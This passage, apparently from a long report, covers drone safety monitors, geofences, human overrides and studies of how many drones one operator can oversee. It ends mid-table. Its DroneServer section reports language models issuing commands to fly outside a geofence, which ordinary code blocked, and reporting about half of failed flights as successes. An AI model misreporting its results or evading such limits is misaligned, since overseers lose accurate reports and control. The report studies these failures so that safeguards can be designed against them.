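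Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain a further condition, called coverage, in *ASTM F3269*. Everywhere the complex component is allowed to operate, there must be a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designer has to build it or forbid the flight. This rule is strict for a rescue drone. Hovering is a good recovery action in open air, but under trees the drone may lose its position fix and drift into a trunk. A drone that can only recover by hovering would have to stay out of the forest.

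The standard also lets a person be either the source of commands that the monitor checks or the backup that takes over. In one example that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, an automatic recovery function is the first backup and a pilot is the second. In another, a German cargo drone ends its flight if it violates its geofence, because losing the aircraft is safer than letting it reach a populated area.

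European regulators are heading the same way with language models. Ramos Silva and Burke report that EASA's draft guidance would allow a large general-purpose model only at the lowest assurance level that carries any objectives, and only if it can't contribute to more than a slight reduction in safety. A manufacturer therefore couldn't base any safety claim on the model itself, and would need an assured monitor and an assured way to stop the aircraft.

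### A command treated as a request

In July 2026, Cleland-Huang's group at Notre Dame applied the same principle to human operators. In *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs*, the operator requests a movement by voice, gesture or on-screen button, and the drone may shorten or refuse it.

The operator first pairs with one drone, which turns to face them. Directions are from the operator's point of view, so "move right" sends the drone to its own left. A move can cover at most 1 m horizontally or half a metre vertically. Each request goes through six steps:

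1. **Interpret:** the software works out what the operator wants and how confident it is. If its confidence is too low, the drone doesn't move.
2. **Validate:** it predicts the path and runs the safety checks.
3. **Constrain:** if the path fails, it shortens the move along the same line until it passes, or refuses if no length is safe.
4. **Execute:** the drone makes the approved move.
5. **Monitor:** the checks continue throughout the movement.
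6. **Complete or abort:** the drone finishes the move, or stops and hovers if a check fails. It can then return to where it started if the way is safe.

A move has to pass all four groups of checks.

| Check | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Terrain | The drone stays above a minimum height, and its path keeps a minimum clearance from the ground and obstacles |
| Separation | The path stays a minimum distance from the predicted path of every nearby drone |
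| Flight envelope | The distance, speed and turning rate are within their limits |
| Confidence | The software is sure enough of the request, the drone's position and the terrain map, and its data on nearby drones is recent |

In a hypothetical example, a drone hovers 3 m above the ground and its minimum height is 2.5 m. To the operator's right, the hillside rises 1 m for every metre across. The operator says "move right". A full 1 m move at constant altitude would leave the drone only 2 m above the slope, so the software shortens the move to 0.5 m. If the operator says "move right" again, the software rejects the command because the drone is already at its minimum height.

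The result depends on the map's accuracy. If the real hillside is a metre higher than the map shows, the shortened move leaves 1.5 m of air under the drone instead of 2.5 m. The confidence check helps only if the software can detect that this part of the map is unreliable.

The model also keeps each move within a sphere of, for example, 5 m radius around an anchor point. But the anchor moves with every accepted command, and no command covers more than 1 m. The sphere can therefore stop a drone that overshoots or drifts, but not an operator who moves it 50 m in 50 commands. Only the terrain, separation and geofence checks limit how far the operator can take the drone.

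The laboratory evidence is thin. The group built prototypes of all three input methods, and the gesture software recognised nine commands, of which the system carried out seven. The drone was a picture in a three-dimensional plot, and it stopped or shortened its moves as intended when the researchers put obstacles in its way. However, they tested the gestures at close range in ideal conditions, left out wind, satellite drift and radio delay, and reported no success rates. The paper's claim that the system can "reliably" interpret voice and button requests therefore goes beyond its evidence. The experiment also didn't measure how often the checks refuse a safe request.

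### The DroneServer trials

There is much more evidence on limits for language models. Ramos Silva and Burke, at the University of California, Irvine, built DroneServer, which gives a language model a set of commands for controlling a drone, such as taking off or flying to a location. They treat the model as an untrusted source of commands. Before any command reaches the aircraft, ordinary code checks who sent it, how dangerous it is, whether it stays within the limits on height, speed and position, and whether it would take the drone across the geofence. If the checking code hits an error, it blocks the command. The checks add a median of 0.12 milliseconds, while the model takes seconds to choose its next step.

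The 2026 revision of their study covers 1,010 simulated flights. Eleven core models from four providers flew 863 of them in the main campaign, attempting eight missions five times each on two autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4. One of the eleven was the same model as another with its reasoning switched off. The other 147 flights involved other models, a flight to the nearest hospital and a long survey. Ramos Silva and Burke scored every flight from its recorded data rather than the model's own account.

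| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Six routine missions, ArduPilot | 8 of 11 models passed at least 90% of trials |
| Six routine missions, PX4 | 7 of 11 models passed at least 90% of trials |
| The same missions, with the length of a timed hold also scored | 1 of 11 on ArduPilot, 3 of 11 on PX4 |
| Orders to fly outside the geofence | The drone stayed inside in all 110 trials |
| Holds of about ten seconds | 26 of 110 were within two seconds of the target |
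| Failed flights, including real ones | The model reported 62 of 124 as successes |

The pass rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers replaced some failed trials with new flights after fixing software defects, but never replaced a successful one.

In the geofence trials, the models were told to fly to a point 50 km away. They declined in 48 trials and issued the command in the other 62, and the server blocked it every time. DroneServer grew out of MAVLinkMCP, which has no geofence. When models flew the same mission through MAVLinkMCP, the drone left the permitted area in 9 of 30 trials. The models' caution therefore prevented many violations, but preventing all of them required the geofence.

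A target 50 km away is easy to refuse, though. DroneServer mostly checks commands, not how the aircraft moves afterwards. It intervenes by itself only in missions it manages from start to finish, where it checks the drone about every two seconds. A drone flying at 10 m/s covers 20 m in that time. If a gust pushes the drone towards the fence, the autopilot has to deal with it. The fence is also two-dimensional, and a command sent by another program can bypass the server.

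The holds went wrong because a language model has no clock. It can let time pass only by calling another function, so the length of a hold depends on how many times the model checks the drone's status and how long each turn takes. Holds lasted from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds, with a median of 8.3. That variation isn't dangerous at 20 m above an empty field, but a model shouldn't be responsible for an instruction like "wait ten seconds for the helicopter to pass" when a timer in ordinary code can measure the wait exactly.

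The false reports matter more for oversight. An operator relying on the model would have learned of a failed mission only about half the time. In five of the 62 false reports, the model had received an incorrect message from the server that the mission was complete. In 23, the server's message was true but easy to misread, usually "success" when the server had accepted a command but the drone had not yet moved. In the other 34, the server's messages were neither false nor easy to misread. In one of those, the model reported the mission complete in the same message that gave the drone's position, 1,209 m from the launch point.

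If the models described all their successful flights correctly, about 6% of the successes they reported were false. An operator could easily come to trust success reports that are right 94% of the time and miss the failures. The mission's status should therefore come from the software that tracks the aircraft's position and progress, not from the model's account.

On routine missions in which the server refused at least one command, the models still completed 10 of 12 flights on ArduPilot and 12 of 15 on PX4. The server's refusals include the rule and a suggested remedy, so a firm limit need not end the mission. In the hospital task, where a model had to look up the destination, 37 of 51 flights succeeded. But a fixed script with no model passed all the routine missions it flew on ArduPilot, faster than the models and with exact timing. The script is the better choice for a task that an operator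 can fully specify beforehand.

The real flights were a small test in safe conditions. Six models flew two small quadcopters in a netted cage about 6 m across, with a 3 m ceiling, a 2 m/s speed limit and a safety pilot holding a switch that could cut the motors. They passed 25 of 27 scored trials. In one task, models from five providers had to roll an imaginary die to choose a direction, then fly a metre that way. All five succeeded on both aircraft, but completing the ten combinations of model and aircraft took 20 attempts. A script also ordered a drone to a point 30 m outside the fence. The server rejected the command, and the drone held its position and later landed normally.

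The "are you sure?" check, which went to the model rather than to a person, did not restrain a manipulated model. Only the limits beyond the model's influence held.

### What a fixed limit can't catch

None of the drones in the DroneServer study left the permitted area, yet 124 flights failed. A fixed limit prevents only what someone has specified in advance and the drone can measure. For example, if a wrong judgement about a bicycle sent a search in the wrong direction, CAIRN's hard limits on height and battery would still allow the whole search.

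A permitted flight can also do harm. A drone hovering low over an injured climber may pass every check on terrain, speed and separation while its rotors blow loose stones onto the climber. Engineers could add a rule about people below, but it would rely on the camera software that confuses people with rocks. Fixed limits are attractive because they are simple to check, and they lose that advantage the more they depend on interpreting the scene.

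Even a simple check that is independent of the planner can miss an error if both use the same sensor. In August 2023, one of the Notre Dame drones had a wrong altitude reading and flew to a waypoint alarmingly close to the ground, and the pilot had to take over. A minimum-height check that used the same reading would have approved the flight. A laser that measures the distance to the ground could have caught the error because it doesn't rely on the faulty source.

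The checking code can have bugs too. Ramos Silva and Burke found and fixed several in DroneServer, including a ceiling check that could have hidden a geofence breach. Such bugs are much easier to find in a short set of rules than in a language model, but even simple rules can be wrong, and Ramos Silva and Burke have not formally verified theirs.

The PX4 autopilot offers six responses to a breached geofence, and each is the wrong choice in some situations.

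| Response | Where it could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The drone keeps going |
| Warning | The operator is looking at another screen |
| Hold position | A helicopter needs that airspace |
| Return to launch | A ridge lies across the straight route home |
| Land | The drone is over a flooded river |
| Terminate the flight | People are underneath |

A crew has to choose one before take-off, and it may not suit every part of the route. After the 734-foot climb, Chambers and colleagues looked for other combinations of human action and drone settings that cause trouble. They ran 700 simulated tests and picked 29 interesting ones for people to repeat with a real controller and a simulated drone. The researchers judged 19 of the 29 problematic. Because they were looking for problems, this isn't an error rate, but it shows how many ways a pilot and an autopilot can interfere with each other.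 In three tests the pilot pressed the switch that should cut the motors. One drone landed immediately, one flew back to its launch point, and the third crashed after what the researchers call a "tug-of-war" between pilot and autopilot.

### When the fence blocks the rescuer

DJI, the Chinese company that makes many of the drones rescue teams use, has the most experience with geofences. For about a decade, its drones could not fly in certain zones, such as those around airports, unless the operator obtained an unlock code. The zones didn't always match national rules. According to DroneDJ (2025), emergency responders with official clearance still had to wait hours or days for a code.

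DJI has dropped the hard limit, turning its no-fly zones into warnings in Europe in 2024 and in the United States from January 2025, according to its *Get The Facts*. In November 2025, DJI (2025) announced the same change for all remaining markets. In PetaPixel's *DJI Says Getting Rid of No-Fly Zones Will Aid Emergency Services* (2025), Adam Welsh, its head of global policy, likened drones to a Cessna, which doesn't stop its pilot from flying anywhere and leaves the pilot responsible for knowing where flight is legal. DroneXL also reports his arguments that no regulator had required geofencing and that it would never have stopped a determined wrongdoer.

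That last argument is weak. Most people who fly where they shouldn't are careless or uninformed, and a geofence can stop them even if it can't stop a saboteur. Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories* quotes Brendan Schulman, who used to hold Welsh's job, as saying there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. DJI replies that the system was always an educational tool and not a means of enforcement, but that is hard to reconcile with the rescuers who couldn't take off without a code.

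Both sides could cite the DJI drone that hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. The collision came days before DJI's American fences became warnings, so that change can't have caused it, but the fence didn't prevent it either. The flight restriction over the fire was new, and Hunterbrook's *CHINA’S DJI, WORLD’S LARGEST DRONE MANUFACTURER, NO LONGER BLOCKS FLIGHTS OVER AIRPORTS* quotes DroneXL's explanation that a drone needs an internet connection before take-off to receive new restrictions. A fence is least likely to be up to date in a disaster, where restrictions change by the hour and the mobile network may be down. An outdated fence could also keep a rescue drone out of an area that has since reopened.

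### Who should prevail

Person and monitor will sometimes disagree, and there are good arguments for siding with each. The best argument for the monitor is that the person may be unable to act. The F-16, a crewed fighter, has a runtime assurance system called Auto GCAS that prevents it from flying into the ground, and F3269 uses ground collision avoidance as a worked example. Hobbs and colleagues describe how Auto GCAS saved a student pilot who passed out in a tight turn in 2016. The aircraft levelled its wings and pulled up while the instructor was still shouting over the radio. A drone operator won't faint from acceleration, but an operator watching another aircraft's video feed is no more likely to stop a descent into a hillside.

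Urgency can also distort a rescuer's judgement. Someone who thinks a child is dying has a strong reason to override a limit and little patience to look for power lines first. The override may also hurt someone other than the rescuer.

On the other hand, the person may have information that the monitor lacks. They may see that the "obstacle" is mist, or have just heard on the radio that the helicopter has left. They also usually bear legal responsibility for the flight, and it's unfair to hold someone responsible for an aircraft that doesn't follow their commands.

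If a monitor interferes too often, its users may turn it off and lose its protection. The designers of Auto GCAS, a collision avoidance system, ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. So the system intervenes only when an alert pilot would already have acted, and pilots can interrupt it, choose a lower level of protection or turn it off.

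A monitor that intervenes late avoids most conflict with a competent operator, who rarely gets that close to the limit. Drones in unstructured environments can't fully copy this approach. In the fence example, 5 m of the 18 m margin was needed only because the drone's position was uncertain. Under trees or beside cliffs, where that uncertainty is largest, a monitor with a wide margin will stop the drone where a person can plainly see it's safe. More accurate position estimates would reduce these conflicts more than any rule about whether the operator can override the monitor.

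For the disputes that remain, it makes more sense to ask what the person might know and who would suffer if they were wrong than to apply a single rule to all limits.

| Limit | What the person may know | Who is at risk | A reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery reserve | A survivor is in view and needs a light to mark the spot | Mostly the drone | The pilot can override |
| Minimum height | The map is wrong and the slope is clear | The drone and anyone below | The pilot can override at low speed if nobody is below |
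| Boundary of closed airspace | The flight has clearance | Crews of other aircraft | Whoever controls the airspace can lift the limit |
| Separation from a crewed aircraft | Rarely anything useful | The crew | No override |

The planner should not be able to override any of the fixed limits. It has no information that it couldn't pass to a person, and a limit it could lift would not protect against its mistakes.

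### What an override should require

An override that takes days is useless in a rescue, but agencies can complete most of the paperwork beforehand. *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, from the Colorado Center of Excellence for Advanced Technology Aerial Firefighting, includes a sample letter requesting that DJI unlock every DJI drone an agency owns, on the grounds that only certified pilots will fly them. Checking an agency's credentials once, in advance, is sensible, but permanently unlocking all its drones is less so because the geofence would no longer protect its pilots from their own mistakes.

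A narrower permission would be safer. DroneServer's confirmation codes expire quickly and each works for only one command, which is a good design if the code goes to a person. Suppose a limit stops a drone from descending below 10 m, and the pilot can see someone under a rock overhang. The screen could show which limit the drone has reached and what could go wrong, and the pilot could press a physical button to lower the minimum altitude to 4 m, within a 20 m circle, for three minutes. The planner must have no way to press that button. Automatic braking, the speed limit and separation from other aircraft would stay on.

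If the override gives the pilot manual control, the software should first check the position of the sticks. A throttle slightly above neutral was enough to send the Notre Dame drone up to 734 feet.

A command to stop a drone should face far fewer checks than a command to override it. In DroneServer, an emergency command to land or return needs no confirmation, and limits on the number of commands cannot block it. Cutting the motors does need confirmation, because the drone would fall on whatever is below. The same distinction suits commands from human operators. If a drone hears what might have been "stop", it should hover, but it should be far more certain before acting on "move right".

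Each override should also leave a record of the limit, the person, the reason they gave and what happened next. The record is partly for accountability, but it can also help improve the limits. If crews override the minimum height on every canyon search and nothing goes wrong, the minimum is probably too high for canyons, but if their drones keep hitting branches, it is probably about right.

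## How many drones can one person oversee?

The usual starting point is fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage with acceptable performance. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a way to estimate it in 2003, commonly expressed as a robot's activity time divided by its interaction time. Activity time is how long the robot works usefully on one round of attention, and interaction time is the part of that period the operator must spend on the robot. If a drone works for 120 seconds per round and the operator spends 20 of them giving it instructions, the fan-out is 120/20, or six. The operator gives each drone 20 seconds in turn and returns to the first just as its instructions run out.

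This assumes that a drone needs help only when the operator is free to give it. In 2008 Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell corrected the estimate by adding waiting time, which includes both the time a drone spends in a queue and the time before the operator notices that it needs anything:

fan-out = 1 + N / (I + W)

Here N is how long the operator can neglect the drone, I is the interaction time and W is the wait. In the example N is 100 seconds, so with no waiting the formula still gives six drones. With an average wait of 20 seconds it gives 3.5, or three whole drones.

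### The queue at the operator's desk

The more drones an operator oversees, the longer each drone waits for attention. Suppose each drone needs attention at random times, once every ten minutes on average, and each request takes the operator 30 seconds on average, with some taking much less and a few much more. If the operator is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, the mean wait is 30 × ρ/(1 − ρ) seconds.

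| Drones | Share of time the operator is busy | Mean wait before the operator responds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 30 s |
| 16 | 80% | 120 s |
| 18 | 90% | 270 s |
| 19 | 95% | 570 s |
| 20 | 100% | Grows without limit |

The simple fan-out ratio for these drones is 600/30, or 20, which is exactly the number at which the operator never catches up. Sixteen drones look comfortable by comparison, since the operator has a fifth of the shift free. But about one request in nine would then wait more than five minutes. (The formula is somewhat pessimistic for large fleets, because a drone that is already waiting doesn't usually make new requests. Waits would also halve if every request took exactly 30 seconds.)

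Operators who share drones can shorten the queue. When two people oversee 16 drones each, requests wait two minutes on average. If they pool all 32 and whoever is free takes the next request, the average wait falls to about 53 seconds. That figure excludes the time that whoever takes over a drone needs to learn what is wrong. Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025), from a meeting at NASA's Langley Research Center, describes a related plan from NASA's Mike Politowicz, in which operators hand over an "unhealthy" aircraft so that one person can concentrate on it.

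The formula fails in a storm because it treats requests as independent. With ten drones, it gives about a one-in-a-thousand chance that ten requests are outstanding at any given moment. A gust front can produce all ten within seconds, raising the mean wait from 30 seconds to 135. Months of records from calm flights would not reveal this, even if the company measured both times perfectly. A single command to the whole fleet, such as Wing's order to land, avoids the queue, but only where the same response suits every drone.

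### Six pilots and up to 96 drones

The best evidence on large fleets comes from the Wing collaboration. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) tested six of Wing's working pilots in hour-long simulated shifts over the Dallas–Fort Worth area. A seventh took part, but the simulator had the wrong settings. Each pilot flew two shifts on the same day. The first had a target of 25–30 drones in the air, launched from either 10 or 24 sites, and the second had a target of 80–100 drones from 24 sites. The large fleet averaged 90 drones in the first week of testing but 62 in the second, and the researchers couldn't explain the drop.

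The drones took orders, flew and delivered by themselves. The pilot watched two screens showing the drones, nearby crewed aircraft, a chat channel and a text weather report. The pilot had to decide whether to pause departures; the researchers left out Wing's other command, the order to land. Every shift had the same six ten-minute parts: a routine period, one approaching crewed aircraft, a routine period, two approaching crewed aircraft, a routine period, and a change to bad weather. The researchers did not intend the crewed aircraft to justify a pause, so only the weather required one.

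The team estimated workload by combining readings from wearable sensors, much like those used in Oregon State's simulated wildfire, into a score from 0 to 100. Scores of 60 or more counted as overload and scores below 20 as underload, meaning too little to do. The pilots also rated their own workload and answered three questions in each part of the shift to test their situation awareness.

| | 10 sites, small fleet | 24 sites, small fleet | 24 sites, large fleet |
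|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | The other 3 | All 6 |
| Shift | First | First | Second |
| Mean drones in the air | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Mean workload from sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Mean workload from pilots' ratings | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Correct awareness answers | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

The sensor-based workload estimates never reached overload and barely changed when the fleet more than doubled. The pilots rated the larger fleet as slightly less work. With that fleet, 54% of their eye fixations were on the display of crewed aircraft and only 19% were on Wing's own interface. Fleet size may have made little difference because the pilots were mostly watching other people's aircraft, and the number of those didn't depend on how many drones Wing was flying.

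### What the averages hide

Four of the six pilots answered wrongly after the weather changed in their first shift. The researchers asked the question about two minutes after the new report appeared and counted a "no" as correct only if the pilot had already paused departures. When they asked again, more than five minutes after the change, three of the four were still wrong. Adams and colleagues attribute the errors to pilots not noticing the change or not acting on it.

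Across the first shifts, 100 of the pilots' 108 answers were correct, an average of 92.6%. Seven of the eight wrong answers were among the 12 about upcoming changes during the bad weather, the one event that required action. Only one of the other 96 answers was wrong. The average therefore comes mostly from periods in which nothing required action, when a pilot could have answered every question about upcoming changes correctly by always saying "no".

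The study's setup may partly explain why four pilots missed the weather update. The researchers couldn't manipulate Wing's normal weather tools, so they changed a line of coded text on a slide, which is easy to miss. They also didn't tell the first two pilots when to expect an update. But at least two of the four knew roughly when it was due.

By the second shift the pilots had seen the whole sequence, including the bad weather at the end, and only one of the four made a weather error again. Everyone flew the large fleet second, so the effects of practice and fleet size can't be separated. If a larger fleet makes the job harder and practice makes it easier by the same amount, the scores will look flat. Practice, or just settling in, plainly had some effect, because mean workload fell over the three routine periods of the first shift, from 31.7 to 25.3 for one group and from 34.2 to 24.5 for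 the other. In the last routine period, the large fleet's score was 27.7, slightly higher than either group's final score in the first shift. With six people, that difference is too small to establish anything, but it is in the direction the older theory would predict.

Underload is the other possible explanation for the missed weather. Performance tends to fall when people have too little to do, as well as when they have too much. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a dial for rare double jumps of its pointer, and they missed more after the first half hour. Wing's pilots were 52 minutes into a quiet shift when the weather changed. Their sensor scores were mostly in the normal range, though, so underload is plausible but not demonstrated.

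### Has the older theory been debunked?

Adams and colleagues write that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones mean worse performance. They do have good evidence against one version of it. Standard workload software adds the same load for each extra aircraft. The team replaced this with a gentler curve, in which workload grows with the logarithm of the number of drones:

w = a(1 + 0.5 ln n)

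where a is the workload from one drone and n is the number in the air. Going from 29 drones to 76 should then raise workload by about 18%. The full model predicted mean scores of 78 and 92, both well into overload, and the pilots scored about 29 with either fleet. For this job, even the gentler curve was badly wrong.

However, fan-out depends on how much attention each drone needs, and in these shifts the drones needed almost none. As interaction time approaches zero, fan-out grows without limit, so the formula predicts a flat workload curve. The study supports the narrower claim that one person can monitor the airspace for a large fleet of delivery drones that operate without help. It didn't include drones that request help, and six pilots would be too few to show that fleet size has no effect, even if the order of the shifts had varied.

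The researchers called this phase a baseline and planned a second one to vary factors they expected to affect performance, such as the area's size and geography. Julie Adams presented only the first phase at the Langley meeting in July 2025, according to Aptima. She told the meeting that communication demands, not the number of aircraft, drove changes in workload and performance. No results from the second phase appear to have come out since.

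### Why four aircraft can be harder than eighty

The four-aircraft wildfire simulation at Oregon State University fits that remark well. The pilots had to monitor the radio constantly for instructions from the "air boss" who coordinated the aircraft and for chatter from crewed aircraft. A pilot avoiding a conflict could easily miss the next instruction. Performance fell most when two aircraft entered the airspace at once from distant places. Wing's pilots also faced two aircraft at once, but they only had to decide whether to pause departures. The university's account doesn't give the number of pilots or the size of the drop in performance, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

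In 2026, NASA and Wisk, a company that develops autonomous air taxis, tested whether one person could supervise three aircraft. *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) describes simulated flights on fixed instrument routes between two airfields in the San Francisco Bay Area. The supervisor didn't steer the aircraft but had to talk to air traffic controllers about all three, both in routine flight and when something went wrong. The researchers measured radio response times, task delays, situation awareness and workload. The announcement gave no results, so we don't yet know how hard it is to supervise three aircraft or whether three is too many. Radio response time is the right thing to measure, because a supervisor who can send one command to 80 drones still can't answer calls from three controllers at once.

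### A hundred robots and a failing network

At the other extreme, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. The evidence comes from a November 2021 field exercise run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, at Fort Campbell, an army base with a mock town for urban training. A commander in a virtual-reality headset sent small drones and ground robots to scout buildings and find targets.

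The team wrote a mission plan beforehand. The commander launched it in stages, then added orders such as "survey this building", mostly without handling vehicles individually. Software chose suitable vehicles, planned their routes and replaced drones that were low on battery. Other people changed the batteries, watched for hazards on the ground and ran the network. The result therefore applies to one person giving orders to a swarm with other people's support.

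The team estimated workload every five seconds and classed 377 of 12,181 estimates as overload, which is 3.1% (the paper gives 3.2%), or about half an hour out of 17 hours. The rate was 16% during a 35-minute period on 16 November, when visitors came to watch and the commander tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. To do this, the commander stepped in early to free drones that were blocking each other's routes, a task normally left to the software. After the visitors left, the rate fell to 5%, even though the commander used more vehicles, some of them simulated.

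The longest unbroken overload of the exercise lasted four and a quarter minutes. It came the next day, when the radio network kept failing while the commander was trying to get orders through to a system with only 30 simulated vehicles. Later in the same shift, more than 100 simulated vehicles were working at once, and the commander's workload stayed mostly normal.

That shift also included a real case of the storm problem. Gusts reached 28 miles per hour, stronger than the team had ever flown in. Soon after the commander launched the mission, drones of one older model began falling, probably because the wind tilted them beyond the angle their software could handle. Teammates were asking for the drones to come back, but the commander couldn't send orders because the display was receiving no position data at the time. The recall began about six minutes after the launch. In a queue model, this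 would be several requests arriving together, but for part of that time the commander couldn't serve any of them.

One of the two commanders described feeling "red lined" when he couldn't rely on the software to choose vehicles. In one early shift, he had to pick simulated drones out of a launch area that also held real ones, knowing that a wrong choice could endanger the safety crew. He had to decide on each drone individually, so he lost the advantage of commanding them as a swarm.

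The overload figure has a serious weakness because the team couldn't measure visual workload, which they expected to be a main part of the job. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so they used an average value from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. The results therefore couldn't show visual overload. Both commanders had also helped build the system and had worked on it since 2017. In The Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research*, Adams was more cautious than the paper's "Yes!" suggests, calling the work a first step and not "a final solution".

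The other team in the same programme had one user control even more vehicles, 174 in total, with 84 of them in the air (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*). The team explains that when robots work independently and each needs its own commands, the operator's effort grows in proportion to their number. It grows faster when the operator has to coordinate robots closely, such as by steering two robots that push on the corners of a box. Software that turns one order into many movements makes such ratios possible by taking that work away from the operator, as long as it selects suitable movements.

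### Watching 24 dots

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simply keeping track of more drones adds to an operator's workload, apart from the orders and conversations that may cause most of it. The 34 participants, recruited online, watched a series of seven-second clips in which 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours flocked across a map. They didn't control any of the drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants then named its colour and rated the clip's workload from 1 to 7.

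When a swarm grew slightly, people tended to report a workload equal to or lower than that of viewers who had watched the larger number all along. When it shrank slightly, they tended to report a workload equal to or higher than that of viewers who had watched the smaller number all along. The effort of watching the larger swarm may linger, in which case an operator who has just handed over two drones in a real operation may not feel any relief yet. But the same pattern would appear if people tended to give a rating close to their last one.

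When the number of drones changed by eight or more, the differences in reported workload faded, but accuracy fell after an increase and rose after a decrease. Hunt and colleagues interpret this as a mental "reset" and count it as support for their third hypothesis. But the hypothesis as first stated predicted that larger jumps would shift workload further from the baseline, and the shifts got smaller. Hunt and colleagues also suggest that designers might use large changes deliberately to clear the lingering workload. That seems unwise for increases, since accuracy fell after them.

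Software can report a missing drone at once, and the researchers say operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems, so 24 should not be read as a limit on fleet size.

### Displays that might raise the number

Even with few drones, an operator can have too much to look at. On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior US Air Force acquisition officer, warned that this could happen to fighter pilots who will direct combat drones from their own cockpits. Earlier proposals ranged from three to eight drones per fighter. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes him as saying that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". This is an experienced officer's judgement rather than a measurement, and a fighter pilot also has an aircraft to fly. But he was concerned about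 the data from all the connected sensors, which can grow while the number of drones stays the same. He proposed a display that makes the decision look simple even though the system behind it is complex.

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt at such a display for building inspection. An operator wearing a mixed-reality headset sees a three-dimensional miniature of the site, which shows the drones, their routes and the unfinished walls in their positions in space. The operator therefore doesn't have to piece these together from a map and several camera feeds. The selected drone appears in detail, while the others shrink to simple markers. The operator can take manual control of one drone while the rest continue autonomously.

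The design changed after pilots tried it. An early version centred the view on whichever drone the pilot selected and then followed it. Pilots could take control faster but lost their sense of the wider mission, so the final version zooms in more gently. Pilots also wanted a flat map and a plain list of alerts next to the miniature, because a detailed picture of the site makes it hard to find which drone has a low battery.

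Xu and colleagues had six professional pilots supervise increasing numbers of simulated drones, up to 15. The pilots could manage five to ten while staying aware of the situation. With more than that, they stopped following the fleet and reacted to problems as the system flagged them. This may be sensible, but the pilot then depends on the alerts to reveal every problem. The tests used the researchers' own display, so they give a useful range for that display but don't show how many drones the pilots could have managed on an ordinary screen. They also assumed a stable, mapped site and careful planning, so the limit would probably be lower for a search in a forest.

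The commanders at Fort Campbell used a similar miniature, which grouped vehicles on the same task into one object with one colour. Grouping gives the operator fewer things to look at, but Hunt and colleagues note that operators often still need to see individual robots to diagnose a fault. A display that hides individual robots makes normal supervision easier but may slow the operator down when there is a fault.

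### An experiment that could settle it

Most of these studies either changed the number of drones and the work per drone together, or changed only the number of drones while the work per drone was close to zero. A better experiment would vary them separately. The table shows four conditions, each with requests that take 30 seconds on average.

| Total requests | Operator busy | With 10 drones, each asks every | With 40 drones, each asks every |
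|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per minute | 50% | 10 min | 40 min |
| 1.6 per minute | 80% | 6 min 15 s | 25 min |

If attention is all that matters, operators should do equally well with 10 and 40 drones in the same row, and worse in the lower row. If the number of drones itself matters, for instance because operators lose track of which drone is where, they should do worse with 40 in both rows. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, asked pilots where a particular drone was and timed how long their eyes took to find it, a measure that would suit this comparison well.

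Each shift should also include a gust that hits half the fleet. If an operator needs 30 seconds per drone, the last of five affected drones waits two minutes and the last of 20 waits nine and a half, so the number of drones matters here even if it doesn't in routine flight. Some operators should have a single command for the whole group and others should not, so that comparing them shows how much of the damage the command prevents.

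The experiment should mainly measure whether operators notice a problem and give the right command in time. Workload should be a secondary measure, because workload scores in the Wing study were reassuring even though most pilots missed the weather. Half of the operators should fly the large fleet first. Shifts should last several hours so that boredom has time to set in. Samantha Emerson of Aptima, quoted in Urban Air Mobility News on the limits to scaling, would add the density of other air traffic, the size of the area and the person's role, which later rounds could test.

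Measuring how fleet size affects operators' responses to unexpected events is difficult because it takes many people. An unexpected event surprises an operator only once, so each person supplies one clean observation. To distinguish reliably between a fleet size at which 10% of operators miss the event and one at which 30% do, researchers would need about 60 operators for each size. That is 20 times as many as flew in each of Wing's small-fleet conditions.

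## Can a person take over in time?

An operator with a single drone and no queue can still respond too late. A takeover, in which a person assumes control or makes a decision that the drone had been handling, has several steps. Suppose a drone that is mapping a wildfire develops a battery fault:

1. The fault begins, and the battery drains faster than it should.
2. Software or a person detects the change.
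3. An alert reaches the operator, if the system has one.
4. The operator works out what is wrong.
5. The operator chooses a response, such as sending the drone home.
6. The command travels over the radio link.
7. The drone carries it out, which here takes as long as the flight home.

The battery has to last through all seven.

### What ten pilots noticed

NASA timed the middle steps in a 2024 simulation. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues had ten certified drone pilots each supervise four simulated drones over a fire. In some of the 15-minute trials, one drone's battery began to drain abnormally fast. In others, a weather inversion cut visibility for all four drones. The pilots could send drones home, land them at a chosen site, or give one drone's route to another.

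Each pilot faced both events twice, once with an ordinary control station and once with a software assistant. The assistant displayed a risk score from 0 to 100 and sent a message whenever the score changed. At a score of 50, the assistant recommended a response.

| | Battery fault, no assistant | Battery fault, assistant | Bad weather, no assistant | Bad weather, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
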